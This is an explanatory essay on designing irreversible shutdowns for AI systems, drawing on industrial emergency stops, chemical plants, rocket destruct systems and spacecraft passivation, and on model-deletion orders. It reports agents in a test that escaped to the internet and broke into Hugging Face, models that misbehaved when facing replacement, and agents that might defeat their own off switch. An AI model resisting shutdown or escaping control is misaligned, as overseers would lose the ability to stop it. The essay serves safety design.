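# Designing irreversible shutdown procedures for AI systems, and whether an AI can detect its own termination

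## What has to end when an AI system is shut down for good

An irreversible shutdown ends an AI system so that nobody can start it again. All running copies stop, the system loses its access to accounts and machines, and any work it delegated to others ends. Its operators also erase its weights, the file of numbers needed to run it. Most shutdowns are reversible, because the company normally keeps the weights and can restart the same system within an hour.

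Designing a permanent shutdown for an AI system draws on safety engineering, which has long experience of halting dangerous machinery, and on computer science, law and decision theory. Designers must also consider whether the system can detect its own termination, a question that older machines did not raise. But before anyone can end an AI system, they need to know what it consists of, because "the AI" is several things in several places.

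### The parts of a deployed system

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that define a model. They are stored in a file that can be copied like any other data, and a company that serves a popular model keeps copies on many machines, as well as backups. An instance is one running copy of a model, together with the text and state it is working on. One set of weights can have thousands of instances at once, each on a different task.

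A model by itself only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out its requests, such as running commands or calling tools. People usually call a model an agent when its harness lets it work through many steps on its own. To act on other people's systems, an agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let it use an account or service. Many agents also have stored memory, which consists of notes and files that outlast one instance and that the next one reads. An agent may also have handed work to other agents or programs, or scheduled work for later.

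Commercial services already keep these parts separate. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the harness runs separately from the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's code runs), the credentials are kept away from the sandbox, and a log of every model call, tool call and result connects the harness to the sandbox. In the older arrangement, everything shared one container, so the run ended when the container stopped. This was inconvenient for customers but useful to anyone who wanted to end the run. With the parts separated, anyone who holds the log can reconstruct the whole run, and a new instance could in principle continue it from where the old one stopped.

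### Work that outlives the instance

Suppose a small company asks an agent to keep its documentation up to date with its code. In its first ten minutes, the agent starts a program that will take several hours to copy all the old pages to an archive. It also schedules a task for two o'clock every morning that checks for changes in the code and rewrites the affected pages. The operator then decides to shut the agent down for good and ends the instance.

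The archive program keeps running because it is a separate process that needs nothing further from the model that launched it. At two in the morning, the scheduler starts a new instance from the same weights, with the same instructions and a token that still works, and the new instance continues the rewriting. This happens without any malfunction or resistance, because neither the archive program nor the scheduler depends on the instance the operator ended.

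The scheduled half of this example is an ordinary product feature. In the documentation for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, Anthropic compares three ways to schedule recurring work:

| Kind of task | Where it runs | Needs the user's machine on | Needs an open session | Survives a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud task | Anthropic's servers | No | No | Yes |
| Desktop task | The user's machine | Yes | No | Yes |
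| Loop | The user's machine | Yes | Yes | No |

Unplugging the computer ends the loop, delays the desktop task, and does not affect the cloud task. Anthropic explains that if a user detaches from a background session without first stopping a waiting loop, the loop stays active and its next round starts on schedule. For cloud tasks, Anthropic gives the owners of team accounts a single switch that stops every member's existing tasks. The switch is not selective, but it also stops tasks that everyone has forgotten.

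Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a worse case, in which a program starts a new task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so that ending the agent triggers further activity. Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown of everything the agent has delegated. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design for software that would manage agents the way an operating system manages programs, lists similar leftovers (unfinished tool calls, tokens passed on to others) and calls for fixed rules to clean them up.

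### Pause, stop, destruction

An AI system can be paused, stopped, or destroyed. A pause halts its instances but allows the same ones to continue later. A stop ends the instances but keeps the weights. Destruction erases the weights and every known copy of them. An irreversible shutdown is a stop followed by destruction.

People can bring an AI system back until the last copy of its weights is gone. Stopping an instance loses its working state unless someone has saved it, but loading the weights again creates a new instance with the same abilities and dispositions. If the log of the run also survives, the stop is little more than a long pause.

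The largest recent example was a temporary withdrawal of access. On June 12, 2026, according to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then restored access in stages, finishing on July 1. Anthropic must have kept the weights while the models were unavailable, since it was able to restore them.

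Deleting a model's weights is not enough to stop the system, either. An instance that has already loaded the weights into working memory can keep running after somebody deletes the file from the disk. And if the credentials, stored memory and schedule survive, an operator or an automatic fallback can put a different model into the same harness, where it will use the old model's notes and carry out its scheduled tasks. Most of what the original system was doing then continues, even though that system is, in a sense, gone.

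### Why a stop can come from outside

A harness sends text to the model, and the model returns text. If part of the reply is formatted as a request, such as to run a command or fetch a page, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. The model computes nothing between calls. Perez, a law professor, gives the example of sending an email. The model only outputs a request, and a program with access to the email account sends the message.

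A model also needs a program to resist shutdown. It can write a command that would disable its own off switch, but the command has no effect until a program runs it. The program is therefore the place to impose a halt. Perez argues that it is conventional software and that conventional measures will stop it, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. These measures work whatever the model writes. The person who imposes the halt doesn't have to be as clever as the model. Lu points out that someone can use a network rule to block the public internet without understanding what the agent is planning.

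This is encouraging, but a harness will run a harmful command as readily as a harmless one. The argument holds only where the harness has no permission to touch the stop controls and the agent cannot find a way around them. In July 2026, by Perez's account, some 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested found a way to communicate with one another and got onto the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some program executed every step at an agent's request. A model can also affect the world without a program executing its requests, because people read what it writes and act on it, as Sienicki and Sienicki note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

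### Controllability, observability and corrigibility

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), technical specification TS 8200 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers part of this. It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller, meaning an authorised human or other external agent, intervene in how an AI system functions. A controllable system must be able to represent its states to the controller well enough to be controlled, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions, which move it from one state to another.

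The second condition does not give the model a veto, because ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that implements the AI and one that implements the control, and hold that the AI does not control itself. On that reading, an instruction to the harness satisfies the condition even if the model would have ignored it.

ISO/IEC also define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and they count every uncertain state as unsafe. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for instructions or cannot execute them. A system that has properly ended cannot listen for instructions either. Both systems are silent, so they look identical to an operator at a console. By these definitions, a silent system counts as unsafe until somebody has evidence that it has ended.

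Getting that evidence depends on observability, which is how far a given observer can infer a state, such as "stopped", from the signals available to that observer. Operators who want to find out whether the system has ended can look at signals like running processes, pending tasks and access that still works. The system may be able to infer that its own end is near, but it has far fewer signals, just the text that the harness passes to it and whatever it can look up with its tools. Any information that reaches the system about a coming stop is a shutdown notice.

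Models sometimes respond to signals of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the maximum amount of text that an instance can work on. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers added resets to the harness to deal with this. Reaching a context limit is not a shutdown, so this is weak evidence about termination itself.

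A designer can decide separately how much the operator and the AI can observe. In the documentation example, the operator had a poor view of the system and mistook a closed session for an ended system. The instance could observe nothing of the shutdown because no notice reached it. Lu recommends monitoring that reports to humans through a one-way channel and feeds nothing back to the agent, but warns that a capable agent may recognise the monitoring anyway.

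Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating them. There are theoretical reasons to expect that many capable agents will lack it. Corrigibility concerns the model's behavior, while controllability concerns the whole assembly of the model and everything it runs with. A perfectly corrigible agent is not under control if it has a nightly task that nobody recorded. A model that would resist if it could may still be quite controllable inside a harness that tightly restricts it, at least while those restrictions hold.

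It isn't good for an AI system to accept shutdown from anybody who asks, either. Perez cites an agent that mistook a stranger for its owner because the stranger had adopted the owner's display name. At the stranger's request, the agent deleted its files, handed over its administrator rights and shut itself down.

### How AI differs from other machines

Emergency-stop standards for ordinary machines can assume that the machine is in one place, that one operator is in charge of it, and that it will not interfere with the stop button. The first two assumptions may still hold for a model on known infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that switching such a system off is practical and effective. They worry about activity that extends beyond one machine, where stopping one instance ends the whole activity only if the other parts depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them too.

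Copying is the most obvious way for an AI system to survive a shutdown. Software can be copied perfectly and cheaply, and people have plenty of reasons to copy it that are unrelated to evading a shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting at the UK foreign ministry, says that engineers regard a single point of failure as a devastating criticism of a design, and that they plan for somebody literally pulling the power supply. The builders of a good service therefore deliberately make it hard to unplug.

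Ownership is the next difficulty. Perez observes that the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the computers can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. In the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but shutting down the agents was up to OpenAI.

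The last difference, which has no precedent among machines, is that a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism that would halt it and act to defeat that mechanism. A train resists a stop only through its momentum. Volkswagen's diesel cars defeated emissions tests, but only because managers and engineers had devised a scheme for them to do so. Perez cautions that the experiments use stylised dilemmas and show that an agent can act against its own shutdown, not that this is common. That possibility is enough reason for a designer to rule out any procedure that works only if the agent cooperates.

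### The order of the work

The design work has a natural order, because most of the decisions need the answer to an earlier one.

1. Make the inventory: every copy of the weights, every instance, credential and store of memory, all delegated and scheduled work, and who controls each of them. Where the records have gaps, Lu notes, the shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated work too.
2. Decide whether the end should be permanent. A stop leaves room to correct a mistake and destruction leaves none.
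3. Settle what evidence triggers the procedure and who may order it. The bar depends on the choice in step 2.
4. Find out what the system could detect of its own termination, and when.
5. Make the system as ready to accept a stop as design and training allow, and test whether it does stop, without letting the procedure rely on the result.
6. Write out the phases, so that whatever depends on the system reaches a safe state and nothing restarts behind the operators' backs.
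7. Erase the weights, then have someone independent check that every item in the inventory has ended.

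## How other machines are stopped and destroyed

Engineers in older fields already do most of the work on that list. They have halted presses, reactors, rockets and satellites for decades, and each poses a different difficulty. A press is easy to stop but just as easy to restart. A chemical plant can be more dangerous during a bad shutdown than while running. Operators have only seconds to destroy a rocket that strays, and a spacecraft may start up again by itself unless they first remove its means of doing so. None of these machines can plan a way around its own off switch, as an AI agent might, so their shutdown designs need some adapting for AI.

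### Factory machines

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the rules for the emergency stop on almost every kind of industrial machine. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must work at all times and in every operating mode, and it must override everything else the machine is doing except other protective functions, such as fire suppression. After a stop, no start command may affect the stopped operations until a person deliberately resets the emergency stop, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

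The documentation agent from the previous section would fail this test. Its operator ended the instance, and at two in the morning a scheduler started another one. In a factory, that would be a start command taking effect on a stopped operation. If an AI service followed the ISO rule, the scheduler would still send a start command at two, but nothing would run until a person had cleared the stop.

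ISO also wants people to be able to press the button without first considering the effects. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand how fast the machine should brake, in what order its parts should halt, and what has to stay on. One of ISO's examples of equipment that may need to stay on is the magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place. If the stop cut the chuck's power, the workpiece could fly off. The designer of an AI service likewise has to work out beforehand what depends on it. If a hospital's managers have to find out during an emergency which wards use an AI agent, they will hesitate to stop it, and it will keep running in the meantime.

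A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators (the parts that move the machine) at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

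According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm in a category 0 stop brakes each joint as fast as it can and may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path and loses power once it has stopped. Category 1 is gentler but needs a working control system, so Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm has exceeded a safety limit or the safety-related part of the controls has a fault. Category 2 is not allowed as an emergency stop, according to the trade magazine Control Design.

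All three have rough counterparts in AI. Killing an agent's process is a category 0 stop, and it may leave a database half changed. In a category 1 stop, the harness would finish or cancel the current request and then end the process. A pause resembles category 2, since everything stays loaded and ready to continue. The robot maker's rule for choosing between the first two also applies. If the operators trust the harness, it can carry out a category 1 stop. If they suspect that the agent has tampered with it, they should end the process from outside and deal with any incomplete database changes afterwards.

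*A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, published by the US standards institute NIST, explains that in a complex installation the emergency stop must also halt equipment upstream and downstream if leaving it running could be dangerous. ISO calls the section of machinery that one stop device governs its "span of control" and requires the designer to define it in advance. This is hard for an AI agent that keeps starting other programs and scheduling new tasks, because they didn't exist when the designer defined the span.

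When an emergency stop button fails, the cause is usually human. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

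Under ISO's standard, an emergency stop complements guards and other safeguards but never replaces them, and it does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. The button ends the emergency and leaves the machine intact, so that someone can reset it and resume work.

### Chemical plants

An emergency stop makes sense only if a machine is safer halted than running, and ISO's standard excludes machines for which this isn't true. Whether a chemical plant is safer halted depends on how the operators halt it.

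In some chemical reactors, two liquids combine and give off heat while a pump circulates cooling water around the vessel. If someone cuts the power to the whole unit, the pump stops, but the liquids that have already mixed keep reacting. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, and the pressure climbs until something ruptures. Perez makes the general point that a process contains its heat, pressure and reactive chemicals while the plant runs normally, but a sudden stop can release them together. Operators would therefore shut off the supply of liquids first and keep the cooling on until the vessel was cold.

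Under US law, a court can order a workplace to stop operating because of an imminent danger, but the order may not keep out the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

Perez lists a plant's layers of protection as the operator's response to an alarm, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. The safety instrumented system performs the automatic shutdown. Its sensors measure a quantity such as temperature or pressure, its logic compares the reading with a preset limit, and its valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when the reading crosses that limit. Engineers normally keep this system separate from the plant's everyday controls, so that a fault in those controls can't both make a shutdown necessary and prevent it.

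Engineers commonly design shutdown valves so that any loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in the industry, although the relevant standard, IEC 61511, doesn't require it. Suppose a digger cuts the cable to a shutdown valve on a reactor's supply line. If the valve needs a signal to stay open, a spring closes it when the signal disappears, and the reaction runs out of material. With a valve that needs a signal to close, the plant carries on without its protection, and perhaps nobody notices until they need it. The safe position depends on the valve, so a spring should close the supply valve but open a valve on the cooling water.

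In a fail-safe design, a blown fuse can halt production unnecessarily. Plants reduce these spurious stops by using several sensors and shutting down only when enough of them detect a fault.

The designer of an AI service has the same choice with an agent's credentials, which can last until somebody revokes them or expire every few minutes unless a separate program renews them. If they expire, a network fault that cuts the operators off from the agent soon cuts the agent off from its accounts too. This follows the ISO/IEC rule that an uncertain state counts as unsafe. Lu's worst case does the opposite, because a program starts a new task when it stops receiving the agent's signal.

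Expiring credentials are less attractive if people depend on what the agent is doing, because expiry would cause the kind of abrupt halt that plants try to avoid, possibly in the middle of a job. The designer has to provide a fallback for the service, such as a simpler program or a person who takes over. Otherwise, losing the signal stops the agent without bringing the service to a safe state.

All this assumes that the shutdown system itself is sound. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, which were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez writes that the investigators discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Without that accident, the operators might have kept running a dangerous process for months, believing the protection was there.

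Whoever built the Triton malware deliberately targeted the shutdown layer. The stop controls of an AI service are also software, so an outsider or the agent itself might attack them. It makes sense to give these controls their own credentials, run them on machines the agent can't reach, and test them regularly by stopping something.

### Rockets

When a rocket goes off course, there is no time for a slow shutdown sequence. Shutting down its engines isn't enough either, because tons of propellant would still fall towards whatever is below. Safety staff at the launch site therefore destroy it in the air with a flight termination system. Time magazine described one in its report on the first test-firing of a Pershing II missile. The missile was throwing off burning fragments before it had climbed two miles, and an Air Force officer pushed a button to detonate small explosive charges on board.

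Explosives that can destroy a rocket in flight can also destroy it on the launch pad, where people are working. Designers therefore require two steps, arming and firing. Arming removes a barrier, often a physical one between the detonator and the main charge, and does no damage by itself. Firing sets off the detonator, but the main charge won't explode unless somebody has armed the system first, so a stray signal or a slip of the hand isn't enough to destroy the rocket.

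ISO requires that one action be enough to stop a factory machine, whereas destroying a rocket takes more than one. The rules differ because a needless stop usually loses a factory some production, while a needless destruction loses the whole rocket. An irreversible AI shutdown involves both stopping the system and destroying its weights. A single button is reasonable for the stop, since it leaves the weights in place. Destroying the weights is better split into two steps, starting with an arming step that someone can reverse.

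A person or a computer can decide to destroy a rocket. In February 1960, the rocket carrying Discoverer X began to swing in pitch immediately after lift-off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, according to an accident report published by the NRO, the US spy satellite agency. The swings grew until the rocket began to exceed the safety limits. The flight safety officer sent the destruct command, and the rocket blew up at about 21,000 feet, less than a minute into the flight.

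In an autonomous system, an onboard computer checks the flight against rules engineers wrote beforehand and issues the destruct command itself if the rocket breaks one. The system needs no radio link and can react faster than an officer at a console, but people on the ground may be unable to correct a badly chosen rule in time.

SpaceX's Starship has a system of this kind, and on the first flight, in April 2023, it worked too slowly. Leaking propellant caught fire at the tail of the booster. SpaceX said the fires cut the connection to the main flight computer, and that it lost control of most of the engines and then of the vehicle (quoted in Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*). The safety system issued its destruct command, but the FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, wrote to the company that Starship broke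 up only "after an unexpected delay". Elon Musk said it took nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023). The FAA's letter mentions 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system.

The computer had detected the problem and sent the right command, but the rocket stayed in one piece. Anyone who had only the command log would have believed that Starship had been destroyed while it was still flying. An operator who revokes an agent's token and sees "revoked" on the screen has the same kind of evidence, because some service may have stored the old token and may keep accepting it for a while. The operator has to try the token to find out whether it still works.

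The opposite mistake happened in April 1957 at Cape Canaveral, during the second launch of the Thor missile. The missile had climbed several thousand feet and seemed to be working well. Then, as The Press' *Missile Off Course* (1957) reported, the safety officer's radar display showed it wandering off course, and he destroyed it for fear that it would kill someone. It had been on course throughout, but a wiring error in the console had made the display wrong.

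The error was believable. The first Thor had exploded on its launch pad in January, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 4*, a history of the Air Force unit that launched it, so another failure can't have seemed unlikely. The destruct system worked as intended, and the weak point was the single display the officer relied on. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, was still reporting on 1 May that the missile had strayed.

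An operator who destroys an AI system because of an alarm may also be relying on a single display. After the Thor launch, investigators still had the console to examine. If an operator erases an AI system's weights, investigators can read the remaining logs, but they can't run the system again to check whether the alarm was right.

Even a justified destruction can endanger people. The Space Review describes another Thor that climbed straight up instead of tilting towards its course, because someone had left a piece of safety wire in its autopilot. The safety staff destroyed it, but they hadn't accounted for high-altitude winds, which carried some of the debris to the area around Orcutt, a town east of the base.

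### Spacecraft

Spacecraft operators have months to prepare for the end of a mission, and they avoid explosions because they want to leave as little debris as possible. They passivate the spacecraft, which means they use up or release its stored energy, mainly propellant, and disable whatever could switch it on again.

Gaia was a European Space Agency (ESA) telescope that mapped nearly two billion stars and other objects. ESA's *Farewell, Gaia! Spacecraft operations come to an end* (2025) explains that the agency built it to withstand radiation storms, micrometeorites and a loss of contact with Earth. Its redundant systems let it always reboot and resume its work, which became a problem when ESA wanted to end the mission. If the operators had simply turned Gaia off, it might have restarted and begun transmitting again once sunlight reached its solar panels. They had to find all the layers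 of redundancy and disable them one by one.

Nogueira, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *The End Is the Beginning Is the End, Is the Beginning*, describe how the team did this on 26 and 27 March 2025:

1. The team uploaded files of prepared commands, including the ones for the final switch-off.
2. It changed the settings of the fault-recovery software, which detects failures on board and works around them.
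3. It set up the radio link for the next day.
4. On the second morning, it loaded the last thruster burn, together with an instruction that would disable most of the fault recovery during the burn.
5. It corrupted two of the stored copies of the onboard computer's software. One of them now contains the names of about 1,500 people who worked on Gaia, along with some 140 farewell messages.
6. The burn used up propellant and sent Gaia into an orbit around the Sun. The team watched it throughout and was ready to break it off.
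7. The prepared commands then shut down the remaining systems, with the transmitters and the processors last. By 08:54 UTC it was over.

The team chose the order in the fourth step carefully. They kept the recovery software on until the burn had been long enough to keep the chance of Gaia returning to the Earth-Moon system within a hundred years close to 1 percent, because a fault before then could have spoiled the whole plan. After that, the burn only had to empty the tanks, so the team could do without the protection. The final chance of return was 0.695 percent, and ESA's limit for comparable missions is 10 percent. An AI service's automatic restarts are similarly useful while its users are moving to something else, but they become a hazard once the operators begin the stop.

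The protective software did interfere earlier. Gaia's team spent the last weeks on technical tests, and the spacecraft twice went into safe mode, in which it turns off many of its own subsystems. The first time, it was turning to an unusual angle towards the Sun, and the tests were delayed by about three weeks. Nogueira and colleagues had left enough spare time in the schedule to absorb the delay. They advise others to do the same, because a spacecraft at the end of its life has to do things it never did in routine operation.

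Gaia's team also had to work with a spacecraft that wasn't designed to be shut down this way. It had no way to vent its tanks, so some propellant stayed on board, although the team's analysis found that this was not a concern. ESA had launched Gaia before its current debris policy came into force, and the mission never had a formal plan for avoiding debris. Operators of an AI service can have the same problem. If the service's builders provided no way to list the tasks an agent has delegated, the people who shut it down years later can't be sure they have ended them all.

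Gaia's transmitters shut down before its processors, so the spacecraft can't have confirmed that the processors had stopped. The engineers' only evidence was the absence of a signal, which is enough for a spacecraft drifting around the Sun but not for an AI system under the ISO/IEC definitions.

Gaia was easier to shut down permanently than an AI system in two respects. ESA could let the onboard computer carry out the last steps of its own shutdown, because it would only run the prepared commands in order. For an AI system, those commands belong in software that the model can't influence. Gaia also had no copies, and nobody is likely to reach the spacecraft and reinstall its software.

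| Machine | Phases | What makes the end irreversible | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machine or escalator | One (power off at once) or two (controlled halt, then power off) | Nothing; a person can reset and restart it | For over twenty minutes nobody pressed the button (Davis station, 2026) |
| Chemical plant | Several, in a fixed order | Nothing; the operators can start it again | Malware got into the safety controllers (2017) |
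| Rocket in flight | Two: arm, then fire | Explosive charges break it up | Too late (Starship, 2023); by mistake (Thor, 1957) |
| Spacecraft (Gaia) | Seven steps over two days | Corrupted software, disabled fault recovery and a distant orbit | No failure in the passivation itself; two safe modes delayed the preceding tests |

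## Deciding whether the shutdown should be permanent

Operators can stop an AI system without destroying its weights. Once the system's instances, credentials and scheduled tasks have ended, destroying the weights does nothing more to resolve the present emergency and only affects what somebody might do with them later. Operators therefore seldom need to rush the decision to destroy the weights, even when they must stop the system quickly. The main exception is when a company can't keep the weights safe, for instance because an intruder is still inside its network.

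### Why destroy the weights at all

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice that someone has stolen its model. The stolen copy may also lack the model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, was, according to Perez, the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had added classifiers to Fable 5 that screened requests and sent questions involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anyone who stole the weights would have had the model without the classifiers.

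Destroying a model also removes the risk that its current or future owners will restart it. A stopped model earns nothing, and the people who decide whether it has become safe to restart may work for the company that is losing money. If the company fails or changes hands, its successors can restart the model without having heard why it was stopped.

Sometimes the owner has no right to the model in the first place, and here regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models.

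### Deletion orders

The best-documented order comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used some of its customers' photos to develop face recognition, which it also sold to businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled customers about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them.

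The final order of May 2021, which Paravision (the company later took the name) quotes in its compliance report, required three deletions:

- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings (strings of numbers computed from a picture of a face) that the company had made without the user's express consent;
- within 90 days, any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

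The last item made the order unusual. Perez points out that without it, the company could have destroyed every photo and kept the model it had collected them to build. The wording also required the company to delete any model that had learned even a little from the photos and, on a natural reading, any later model built on it.

*FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, who argued that companies should give up algorithms gained by deception, just as the agency routinely makes them hand over money earned that way. In a statement printed with the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), Commissioner Rohit Chopra complained that earlier settlements had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology they had improved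 with improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice of making companies give up algorithms to the Cambridge Analytica case, which came before Everalbum.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. A year later it had to file a compliance report, in which it wrote one sentence about the deletions, confirming that it had submitted the statements on time. The report is public because the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, asked the FTC to publish it, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The company had already said before then that the data and algorithms were gone. Perez sees verification as the central difficulty with such orders, because weights are quick to copy and further training can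 make a derived model hard to recognise. The threat of prosecution for a false statement therefore gives some assurance, but only if somebody can find out that the statement was false.

Later orders follow the same pattern. In 2024 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected for a face-recognition system, along with any models derived from them, within 45 days. The required proof was again a sworn statement. The order also barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years, so it covered replacement models too. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) also lists Amazon Ring and Kurbo, a WeightWatchers service, among the companies in model-deletion cases.

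The most recent deletion involved data from 2014, when the dating site OkCupid gave user photos to Clarifai, which trained face-recognition models on them. OkCupid settled with the FTC in late March 2026. The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the agency on April 7 that it had deleted the data, and told a congresswoman's office on April 16 that it had deleted any models trained on the data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. After twelve years, an outsider has little hope of reconstructing where copies of a model went.

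The FTC may issue fewer such orders in future. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deletions of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". He did not rule out any option but wanted a remedy that solves the problem.

These cases establish that a regulator can require the destruction of a model and of the models derived from it. They are weak guidance on when a model is too dangerous to keep, because the FTC was trying to deprive companies of something they had gained unfairly. The Everalbum order contains an exception that anyone planning an irreversible shutdown should copy. The company could keep material that a court, a government agency or the rules on evidence required, provided it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the requirement ended,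 the company had 30 days to confirm that it had deleted that material too.

### What destruction loses

The exception exists because a destroyed model can't serve as evidence. Investigators can use the weights to test what a system would have done in cases its logs don't cover. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag suspicious claims for childcare benefit, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused some 26,000 families of fraud. An investigator who still has such a model can change the nationality on a family's file, run the model again and see how the score changes. Without the model, the investigator would have to infer the effect of nationality statistically from the old scores, and the authority's lawyers could dispute that inference for years.

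Frimpong contrasts this with a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women's applications. Nobody audited that tool independently, and there is no verified account of how it had affected recruiters' judgment. If Amazon had kept the model, an auditor could at least have established what advice recruiters had been getting, though the model alone wouldn't have shown how that advice affected their judgment, because recruiters' habits aren't in the weights.

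Governments have started to order preservation. The European Commission told X to keep its internal documents and data on the chatbot Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. A company could dispute whether "data" includes model weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July, explicitly lists them among the things a company under a shutdown order would have to preserve.

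The need to preserve evidence is a reason to delay deleting a model more than a reason to store it permanently, since investigations end. Losing a fallback can matter for longer. When a new model turns out to be worse than the one it replaced, the obvious remedy is to bring back the old one, which is impossible if the operator erased it when the new one arrived. Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5 also depended on having a weaker model available.

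Alarms can also be mistaken. In 1957, a false alarm led the Air Force to destroy a Thor missile in flight. An AI operator has time to check the alarm before making the shutdown permanent, because a stopped model poses no immediate danger.

### A disputed stop

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best available test of this. The US Commerce Department issued its directive against foreign users three days after Fable 5's public release, and applied it even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Perez reports that Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through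 a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic complied with the directive while arguing against it. It then trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again nineteen days after the directive.

A shutdown order is easier to obey when everybody knows it can be reversed. If the government had ordered the models destroyed on the same evidence, the company would have had good reason to go to court before complying, and might have kept the models running in the meantime. The repair was a new classifier, which sits outside the model, so erasing the weights would have destroyed the most expensive part of the system to fix a fault in a cheaper one.

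The episode also gives some support to the other side. The new classifier blocked the demonstrated bypass, but not necessarily every other one, and a company with its flagship product offline had strong reasons to regard that as enough. The public record doesn't settle whether the original alarm was justified or whether the models were restored too soon. If restoring them was a mistake, though, the government and Anthropic could withdraw them again.

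### Promising to keep retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly or used significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses about future models, without promising to act on them.

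Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Some users value a particular model and are worse off when it is retired, and researchers want to study old models. The last and most speculative reason was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement could affect.

Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter to write. The constitution Anthropic published for its models the same month includes an exception to the promise for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. An order like the one against Everalbum would presumably qualify.

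One argument for storing models instead of erasing them is that a model that expects erasure has more to lose from a shutdown, and so has more reason to misbehave to avoid it. A promise of storage addresses this only if the model believes the promise and its goal is its own survival. If its goal is to finish some project in the world, being stored while the project fails gains it nothing. Dangerous models are a difficult case because they are the ones operators most want to destroy, but also the ones whose cooperation would be most valuable. If a company breaks its promise, later models may learn of this from their training data and discount the promise.

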